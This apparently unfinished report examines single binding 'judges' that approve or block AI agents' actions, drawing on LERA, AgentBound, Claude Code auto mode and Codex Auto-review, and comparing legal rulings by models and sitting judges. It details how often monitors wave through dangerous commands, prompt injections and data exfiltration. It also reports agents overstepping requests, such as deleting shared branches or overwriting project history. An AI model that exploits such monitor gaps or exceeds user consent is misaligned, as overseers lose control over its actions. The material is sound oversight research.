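# Who Has the Final Say over Actions Recommended by AI: The Legitimacy and Accountability of a Single Binding Judge

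## What is a judge component, and when is its verdict final?

A judge component is the part of an AI system, either a person or software, that approves or rejects an action before the system carries it out. Designers add one because an AI system that can act can send money, delete files or cut off someone's income, and mistakes in such actions are often hard to undo. A judge component raises the engineering question of whether the check works, and the political and legal questions of what entitles the judge to decide and who can correct it. The answers all depend on what effect a verdict has.

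### From recommendation to action

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency pays a claimant a monthly allowance. An AI system, the proposer, compares her declared income with tax records, finds wages she did not report and recommends stopping the payment. The judge examines the case and approves or rejects the recommendation. A gate between the judge and the payment system lets the instruction through only if the judge has approved it, and the payment system then cancels next month's transfer. The agency keeps a record of what the proposer recommended, what the judge decided and why. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the company that built the model is the developer.

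The judge can make two kinds of error. If the wages belong to another woman with the same name and the judge approves the recommendation anyway, that is a false approval, which harms the claimant. If the claimant did hide the wages and the judge rejects the recommendation, that is a false block, and the public bears the loss.

The judge and the gate can fail independently. Even a careful judge can be bypassed if the payment system also takes instructions through another channel, and a gate that works perfectly will still enforce a careless verdict. The proposer and the judge also need to be separate, a principle that accountants and security engineers call separation of duties. If one model both recommends the stop and approves it, the approval is not an independent check. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, applies the principle strictly.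 Even senior reviewers cannot approve documents they wrote, and the system enforces this rule where it changes a document's status, so tampering with the user interface does not get around it.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) puts the whole chain into one design, AgentBound, for software agents that spend money or send messages on an owner's behalf. AgentBound first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form that lists the operation, its target, the parameters, the risk and the context. It then checks the action independently against three sets of rules. The permissions the owner has delegated determine whether the agent may take this kind of action at all. A signed list of the owner's own rules determines whether the owner would want it done now. A contract for the website or service states what the action would change there and whether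 anyone could reverse it. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest result.

In Kaul and colleagues' worked example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The delegated permissions allow it, but the owner's rules require review, so the campaign waits for a human to approve it. AgentBound writes a receipt that ties the decision to the exact versions of the rules behind it, and both the agent and the AgentBound service sign the receipt. An outside auditor can then use it to rerun the decision later. The design shows how the parts fit together, but Kaul and colleagues report no test results that would show how well they work.

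### Advisory, binding and final

A verdict is advisory when the rest of the system may ignore it, for example when the judge marks the recommendation "reject" but a caseworker can still press the stop button. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes a roughly similar arrangement in the courts of the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, where software in a pilot project analyses similar past cases and recommends a sentencing range to the human judge.

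A verdict is binding when the rest of the system must obey it, and the gate enforces this. If the judge rejects a proposal to stop a claimant's payment, the gate keeps the payment going, whatever the proposer outputs next and however sure the caseworker is that the claimant cheated.

A verdict is final when no one can appeal or reopen it. A verdict can be binding without being final, as the benefits case shows. Suppose the judge approves the stop on 3 March. The payment ends that day, and nobody inside the agency can keep it going. The claimant appeals to a tribunal, which finds in June that the agency mixed up two people's tax records and orders it to restore the allowance and pay the arrears. The verdict was fully binding from March to June, but it was never final because the claimant could appeal it.

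A verdict that can be appealed may still be final in some of its effects. If the claimant lost her flat in April, the tribunal can give back the money but not the tenancy. An appeal is also little use to someone who never learns that a judge approved anything. False approvals are more likely to come to light than false blocks, because a claimant whose money stops has every reason to complain, while nobody complains that a payment has wrongly continued. Unless the agency audits rejections, its judge's false blocks may never be corrected.

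This report uses "sovereign judge" to mean a single judge whose verdicts are both binding and final. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. "Sovereign" here means unreviewable, which is close to what the philosopher Thomas Hobbes meant by it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses the word differently. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom distinguishes an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign, which acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of possibly long-range goals. The summary adds that an AI doing an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign. The agency's proposer could therefore be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, working through thousands of files unprompted, while a judge that only answers yes or no, and is not a sovereign in that sense, has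 the last word on every file. The title of *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for approving changes to computing infrastructure, uses the word in a third sense, to mean national control over AI systems and data.

### Who or what can be the judge

There are four candidates: a person, a set of fixed rules, an AI model and a panel.

A person is the most familiar kind of judge, usually with software deciding which cases that person sees. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI systems, software returns Allow, Deny or Approve. Confusingly, Approve means that the action waits until someone in the organisation approves it.

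Fixed rules give the firmest guarantees. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a scheme in which a language model must pick its proposal from a finite list of action types, and a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it. Under the paper's theorem, if the checker works correctly and every action has to pass through it, no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action run. The theorem guarantees only that the rules are enforced, so a checker with the rule "stop the payment when undeclared wages exceed 500 a month" will also stop the payment to the woman whose recorded wages were earned by someone else with her name.

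An AI model can read the whole file instead of testing a few fields, much like the second models that review a coding agent's commands. AI researchers use the word "judge" for a model, though mostly for one that evaluates another system's output. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a more active version that runs explicit checks before it reaches a verdict. It may retrieve a document, inspect files, hand part of the check to another model or exchange critiques with a second judge. At the benefits agency, such a judge could pull up the tax record and compare dates of birth. It is a judge component, in the sense used here, only when a gate waits for its answer, which excludes an evaluator whose scores go into a research table and cannot stop an action.

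A panel combines several judges. In a case study in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, local rules first reject any proposal that breaks the operator's restrictions on where data may go, several validators review what remains, and high-stakes actions need signatures from more than one human operator. The main design choice in a panel is how to resolve disagreement. In AgentBound, the strictest answer wins, so every member has a veto. This reduces false approvals but increases false blocks. If each of three members wrongly rejected 5% of sound proposals, independently of the others, the panel would wrongly reject about 14%. A majority vote would produce fewer false blocks but more false approvals.

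### LERA: blocked unless approved

*LERA*, a conceptual proposal by an independent researcher (Liu, 2026), makes the most insistent case for building the judge into the structure of a system. Liu argues that engineers model goals, optimisation, execution and feedback in detail but leave someone outside the system to decide whether it should act at all. In Liu's view, judgment governs a system only if it comes before the action and the system cannot bypass it. Liu says the usual safeguards fail this test because most systems with a "human in the loop" can still act when the human does not answer, organisations in a hurry skip approval steps or fill in the paperwork afterwards, and emergency stops work only once something has begun to go wrong. These complaints are plausible, but Liu gives no figures for how common any of these problems is, and a well-built approval step would already meet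 both conditions.

LERA has two parts. A judgment layer takes in whatever is relevant to the case, which may include algorithmic analysis, rules and human opinion, and issues a single signal that permits or forbids the action. The layer has no power to act. A separate gate blocks every route to execution until it receives a signal to proceed, which only the judgment layer can produce. No action can therefore occur without a judgment, however capable or insistent the proposer is. Liu compares the arrangement to a circuit breaker, since no current flows until the breaker closes.

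The practical difference is what happens when the judge does not respond. Usually, an action runs unless someone stops it, which Liu calls "Default-Execute". LERA replaces this with "Default-Block", under which no action runs unless the judge has approved it. If the caseworker who serves as judge is ill for two weeks, for example, forty recommendations to stop payments might pile up. Under Default-Execute, all forty payments would stop without review, whereas under Default-Block they would continue unless the judge approved stopping them. Liu deliberately accepts the delay in exchange for safety where actions are irreversible.

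The new default, though, preserves the existing state of affairs, whether or not that helps the claimant. If the proposer had recommended *starting* forty payments to people with no income, the same two weeks of silence would have left all forty without money. Somebody has to choose which events count as actions that need approval, and that choice determines who is harmed by delay.

Liu acknowledges that LERA covers only whether a judgment takes effect, not whether it is correct. Liu writes, "The authority of judgment is a governance problem", and assigns its quality to optimisation. A caseworker who approves every file after two seconds would therefore satisfy LERA completely. No gate can detect this habit of approving recommendations without examining them, which is known as rubber-stamping.

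LERA also does not settle who the judge should be. Liu leaves that to "governance choice" but holds that, for now, only people and the institutions they run can bear responsibility for irreversible harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) places the human role one level higher. It allows people to delegate execution, checking and routine decisions to machines, as long as people or institutions keep the authority to set and revise the purposes the machines serve. On this view, the benefits agency could let software judge each case if officials wrote the standard and could change it. LERA would permit either this arrangement or a human verdict on every file.

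LERA's claims to be new and "non-bypassable" both need qualifying. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that databases and operating systems have long separated the request for an operation from its execution, and *Faramesh* (2026), from the same month as LERA, makes much the same diagnosis, that existing agent systems treat execution as admissible by default. Both weaken Liu's claim that nobody had formally described the missing place for judgment. By Liu's definition, nobody can bypass a structural condition "without altering the system's architecture", and engineers often alter architectures. The gate binds the proposer and the caseworker, but whether it binds the people who maintain it depends on the organisation and cannot be determined from a diagram of the software.

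### Earlier designs

Control engineers were building such monitors decades ago. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates one early design, Simplex, to twenty years earlier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general approach, called run-time assurance: a main controller, such as a pilot or an autopilot, issues commands, and a simpler mechanism passes them through unaltered unless they would endanger the system, in which case it substitutes a safe command. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. This is "run unless stopped", which makes sense because a jet in flight cannot wait for permission to move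 its controls. The system's verdict was not final either, because its requirements let the pilot interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the system off. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied the idea to ethics. His team's "ethical governor", a separate module, checked an autonomous weapon's proposed uses of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocked any they prohibited. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, and that Arkin and a colleague later rebuilt it to monitor exchanges between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Later designs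 surveyed in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) simulate an action's consequences before permitting it or combine learned risk estimates with explicit duties. The governor's refusal bound the robot, but people could override it. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that the system would explain the refusal to the operator, that two people would then have to approve firing, and that military lawyers would receive a message to review afterwards. He did not know whether the US Defense Department would ever use the system.

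### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. It differs from perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept that right. Claimants might trust a judge that has no right to rule on their income, or resent one that does. Liu uses a weaker definition, under which an action is legitimate once the judgment layer has approved it. That approval shows that the procedure ran, but not whether the agency had any right to give this judge the job.

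Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. A signed receipt makes the decision easier to explain, but it isn't enough for accountability. At the benefits agency, someone must be obliged to answer when the tribunal asks why the payment stopped, and the tribunal must be able to impose consequences if the answer is inadequate.

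## How does a software judge work, and how often is it wrong?

Coding agents are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a user's computer. They used to ask the user for approval before each risky command. In March 2026, Anthropic began letting users of its agent, Claude Code, hand those approvals to a model by switching on "auto mode", and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default on several plans. OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its agent Codex in April 2026. Both companies have described how their judges work and published error rates.

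The error rates matter because a model judge gets its authority from the controller that enforces its verdict, not from any assumed reliability of the model. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking an agent's work in stages, makes this point about authority.

### A request to Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example that the company adapted from its log of incidents. A programmer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program that pile up as people work on it. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. But the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

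Many of the agent's actions never reach the judge. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the project because the version history can undo an edit. Other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder go to the judge unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. The delete command therefore goes to the judge.

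The judge is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described. It receives the programmer's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of earlier commands, which may contain hostile text from a web page, so that neither can influence the judge's decision.

The model first acts as a fast filter that outputs a single word and is instructed to block when in doubt. The command runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on consent. Under that guidance, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, the judge rejects an irreversible deletion on a shared server if the user only made a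 vague request to clean up.

Claude Code sends the agent the rejection, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask the programmer. After three rejections in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the person to step in. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process.

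### A request to Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. If a programmer asks it to fix a failing test and the fix needs a package from a website that the sandbox blocks, Codex has to ask permission to download it. Under manual approval, work stops until the programmer answers, while under Auto-review a second Codex agent answers instead. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting.

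According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript usually contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their output. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. It returns a decision and a rationale. In an account of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) adds that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

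If the reviewer approves the download, it starts. If the reviewer rejects it, Codex passes the rationale to the agent with an instruction to take a materially safer route or stop and ask. The agent's current turn ends after three rejections in a row, or after ten rejections among the last fifty reviews in that turn.

The programmer can also pick a rejected action from a list and approve it for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry and takes the programmer's approval into account, but it can still refuse if the written policy does not let users overrule that kind of rejection. In those cases the reviewing model's decision overrides the programmer's, at least while Auto-review is on.

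The two companies gave their judges different amounts to read. When Anthropic tried also giving its judge the agent's messages and the command output, the judge did worse on real cases of an agent overstepping. With only the commands, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

A narrow view also has drawbacks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge confined to a fixed packet of text may lack the fact that decides the case, such as what a database currently contains. Anthropic accepts one such gap. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. By August 2026, Anthropic was supplying some of the missing facts, including whether a repository (a program's shared store of files) is public and whether a command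 might discard unsaved work, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Judges that gather their own evidence may not solve the problem. The survey compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, although those benchmarks mostly tested agreement with preferences, not skill at finding evidence.

### Rejections reach people, approvals take effect

In both systems, approved actions take effect at once, while rejected ones can reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review. Auto-review approved 713, which went ahead, and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so no user was asked about an action that Auto-review had approved.

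Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions, so the snapshot fits OpenAI's estimate that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure measures working time, while OpenAI's counts stops, so comparing them does not show which judge interrupts less.

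This arrangement saves a great deal of time, but it directs human attention to the less harmful kind of error. When the judge wrongly blocks an action, the agent has to try again, and if the blocks continue, someone who can overrule them finds out. When the judge wrongly approves a deletion, the damage is done before anyone can object. Codex can log its approval decisions, which gives some protection afterward. At OpenAI, when a security alert points to Codex, an AI system examines those logs and passes its analysis to the security team, though this helps only with harm that triggers an alert.

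A rejection in these tools binds the agent but is usually not final. A Claude Code user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand, even when the judge has instructions never to approve it.

### What the developers measured

The table gives the main error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode and Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported for Auto-review. Each company measured its own product.

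| Judge and test | Sample | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% | – |
| Auto mode: synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode: employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026: planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Auto-review: synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | not given | 9.7% | – |
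| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections | not given | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review: real requests that users had approved | not given | – | 0.9% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. A tool call is a single operation the agent attempts, such as running a command.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. But there were only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a general request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but found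 no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 11% comes from a later version of the judge. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also gave the judge clearly dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them. These commands were meant to be obvious, so the result may overstate the judge's accuracy.

OpenAI's low figure for prompt injections covers three categories of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the share that Auto-review approved rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block and that researchers often agreed with the judge. On another test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of cases, but a case counted as caught if it rejected even one action in the sequence.

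The 0.9% figure for harmless actions is the share of requests that users had approved but Auto-review would have refused. Nobody established that the users were right, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld part of the test set from Anthropic, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, the strengthened judge missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught.

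Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. The result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's judge works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models without a judge. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without OpenAI's reviewer or sandbox, so the two together prevented about 70% of those successes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and it may perform differently.

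Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because users choose the review mode themselves. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. But some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, serious harm would be more common in the manual sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

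### Why most rejections can be wrong

The number of mistakes a judge makes also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the judge catches 89% of them, the rate in Anthropic's August study, it would stop about 9 and let about 1 through. If it wrongly blocked 1% of the other 9,990 actions, it would stop about 100 harmless ones. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured on its employees' tool calls, it would stop about 40.

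So the judge issues about 49 rejections, and only 9 of them, or 18%, stop anything dangerous. In general, if *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it blocks, then

share of rejections that are correct = *dr* / (*dr* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of the same judge's rejections would be correct. The judge would be just as good at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, but there would be fewer dangerous ones to find.

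By the same arithmetic, the judge approves about 9,950 actions, and only one of those approvals is wrong. But a judge that approved everything would also be right 99.9% of the time, because almost every action is harmless. A 99% approval rate is therefore no evidence that a judge is good or bad.

Anthropic's fast filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 850 of the 10,000 actions in the example, and misses 6.6% of the real cases of overstepping. Adding the slower check cuts the false blocks to about 40 but raises the misses to 17%. By the same formula, the check spares the user some 810 needless blocks and lets roughly one more dangerous action through. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the harm the extra action does, which could range from deleting a scratch file to deleting a customer database.

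About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contain at least one rejection. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the judge is effective, which may be right, but wrongful rejections alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless tool calls has a nearly 10% chance of at least one wrongful rejection.

### Models against sitting judges

Whether an agent went beyond its user's request is a fairly narrow question. Courts decide broader ones, and several researchers have tested how models handle them. In the best-known experiment, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. In an earlier experiment, 31 sitting US federal judges had decided the same appeal.

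The case comes in four versions. The defendant appears either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. Only precedent should matter to someone who applies the law strictly. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o.

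Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, they report that they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude's draft suggested that such a model could be useful where strict application of rules is desirable. Posner and Saran added a note doubting that there were many such cases.

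Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared the newer GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, this time on a more ordinary dispute about which state's law applies to a car accident. The French news report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. Some participants had to apply Wyoming's fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply South Dakota's more flexible standard, which looks to the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which side seemed more sympathetic.

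GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case and the judges in 52%, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic side. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, and GPT-4.1 50%.

Posner and Saran argue that the human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result, so they do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Their argument is more convincing for South Dakota's standard, which gives judges some discretion, than for Wyoming's rule, which gives them very little. Some of the judges' departures were also plain mistakes. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions that the human judges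 sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The experiments show that models can follow clear law very consistently, but they do not distinguish the judges' wise departures from their careless ones.

At the benefits agency, a judge component of this kind would apply the wage threshold without favouritism. It would also stop the payment in the unusual case where an experienced official would see a good reason to continue it.

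### Inconsistency and leniency

GPT-5's perfect score came from one well-defined legal question. *LLMs in Court* compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on a range of legal tasks and found that they interpreted the same material differently. Small changes in the wording of the prompt could change a model's legal conclusion. An agency that replaced its model or edited the prompt could therefore change who keeps their benefits without changing any rule.

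*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models differed substantially from one another, varied between runs and occasionally refused to answer. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, here the tendency to let someone's prestige influence a judgment about them, but more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to regard people as morally better because someone has wronged them. The paper concluded that such problems limit the immediate use of these models to assist judges.

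An agency could run the judge several times to reduce random variation, but this would not remove a consistent bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared chatbots' answers to questions about legal reasonableness with people's answers. The chatbots answered more uniformly, sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and tended to favour the government and corporations. A benefits agency should worry especially about the bias towards the government, which is a party to every case the agency decides.

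Model judges also tend to be lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which a model judge scored contract reviews and code. One program kept claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually have crashed. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error message, which the judge praised as defensive. In a contract case, however, the judge failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term, because the agent had missed a stray semicolon.

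Rewriting the judge's instructions did not help. Over four rounds of revision, exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. The only change that worked was making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement to 51.9%, or 28 of the 54 repositories in the test, compared with 25 at the start. However, a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories, and all the tests used a single family of models. The result suggests a promising way to build a judge, but it does not measure how reliable model judges are in general.

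A software judge may also be lenient towards its own work. Wahi cites two studies on this. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues documented that models prefer text they generated themselves, and in 2025 Li and colleagues found that a judge also favours models that learned from the output of the judge's own model family.

This matters for the coding tools because Anthropic uses a Claude model to review Claude, and OpenAI uses one Codex agent to review another. Each judge is a separate component with its own task. Anthropic's judge does not read the agent's prose, which may weaken any such preference. The published error rates do not measure this effect separately, so its size in these products is unknown.

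### One judge in four roles

In a September 2026 paper, Wahi argues that a single judge does four incompatible jobs at once: it collects the facts, makes the case for approval, makes the case against, and decides. Because one model does all four in a single pass, it never tests the two cases against each other. Wahi proposes giving each job to a separate role with its own instructions.

The Examiner lists the facts and may not comment on quality. The Advocate argues for the highest score that the record supports. The Challenger looks for defects, and a verified defect triggers a fixed penalty. A serious memory leak, for example, limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5, however good the rest of the program is. The Adjudicator checks the Challenger's findings against the record, weighs both arguments, and writes its reasons before its scores.

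In Wahi's examples, the judge sometimes described a defect accurately and then excused it. Under the new design, the Challenger would establish only whether the defect exists, and a rule would set a fixed penalty for it. At the benefits agency, a similar rule might forbid any stop while the dates of birth in the two records differ, whatever the Advocate argues.

Wahi has not tested the four-role design and makes no claims about its performance. It would need four model calls instead of one, and Wahi warns that adversarial debate can raise confidence without raising accuracy. The Adjudicator would still decide alone, so the design improves how a single judge reaches its verdict but gives no one the power to overturn it.

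Wahi's main recommendation, which the team put into practice, is to take final authority away from the model. In the team's system, a second model reviews proposed changes to an agent's instructions, but the system rejects any change that fails simple mechanical checks, even if the model approves it. After a change goes through, the system measures the results and reverses the change if performance drops.

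Over about fifty rounds, these controls intervened thirteen times. In six of those cases, the model had approved a change that made the agent worse, and one such change cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The model could read a proposed change but could not predict its effects. Wahi's system could try a change and undo it, which is not possible when a judge rules on irreversible actions.

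### Decisions without an answer key

Calculating an error rate requires knowing which verdicts were right. In the coding tests, that depends largely on what the user wanted. Deleting the shared branches was a mistake only if the programmer did not want them gone. Neither a claimant's wishes nor the agency's settle whether the state should stop her allowance, so the 0.4% and 17% error rates measured on programmers' commands cannot be used as estimates for a judge of benefit decisions. Even in programming, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

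Errors are hard to measure in criminal sentencing because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges this and uses the average of judges' sentences as a substitute. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately, but this follows only if the average is close to the right sentence. If judges as a group are too harsh on some kind of defendant, a model that reproduces their average will score well and be just as unfair. The study does support the claim that models could make a sentence depend less on which judge a defendant gets.

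Mistaken facts are another source of error, which Posner and Saran's experiments did not test because they gave the model a prepared account of the facts. The wrongful stop at the benefits agency came from confusing two women with the same name. A model that answers legal questions perfectly could still apply the law to the wrong woman's wages.

*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* argues that replacing a judge with software can affect the legal system even if the decisions and their justifications stay the same, because a legal process produces more than those two things. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner made a related argument in his lecture. He said that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce in software.

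He also doubted that a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Neither answer is clearly an error in a truly close case, so his preference does not depend on the human being more accurate.

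## Does a human who gives final approval really decide?

People often respond to unreliable software by requiring a person to approve every important action. This protects people only if the approver examines the action and is willing to refuse it. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published evidence that many approvers do neither. Users who review actions manually approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

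### The planted command

Anthropic recruited the 1,053 paid testers mentioned in the previous section through a research vendor, for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

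Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode's judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The judge blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software judge missed, about 5%. If people behaved the same way when reviewing whatever the software let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

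Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though part of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so made up a larger share of the testers who saw the later commands.

The study has limits. Anthropic sells the product it tested, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A programmer responsible for a live customer database would probably check commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error. Still, the gap is 75 percentage points, and the artificial setting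 would have to explain nearly all of it for human review to perform about as well.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the planted command. As with a software judge, a high approval rate may simply mean that most of the requests were harmless.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request and wrongly blocks 2.9% of the harmless ones will approve 97% of all requests, and so will a reviewer who catches none of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 3.0% of the harmless ones.

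Anthropic has other grounds for thinking that users approve actions without much thought. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly capable of pushing back. That comparison is only suggestive, since someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. Users' choice of settings is stronger evidence, because many have arranged not to decide at all. Some 62% have at some point either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

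To detect rubber-stamping, an organisation has to measure both how often its reviewers catch planted errors and how often they reject sound recommendations, because a reviewer who refuses everything will also catch every planted error. The benefits agency could hide twenty test files in each caseworker's queue, each with a tax record that plainly belongs to someone else, and set the gate so that none can affect a real payment. If two caseworkers both approve 97% of their real cases, but one catches eighteen of the planted errors and the other catches three, the first is reading the files and the second probably isn't. Obvious errors test only attention, so the agency would also need some subtle ones to test whether its staff can spot mistakes that take work to find.

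### Officials who seldom refuse

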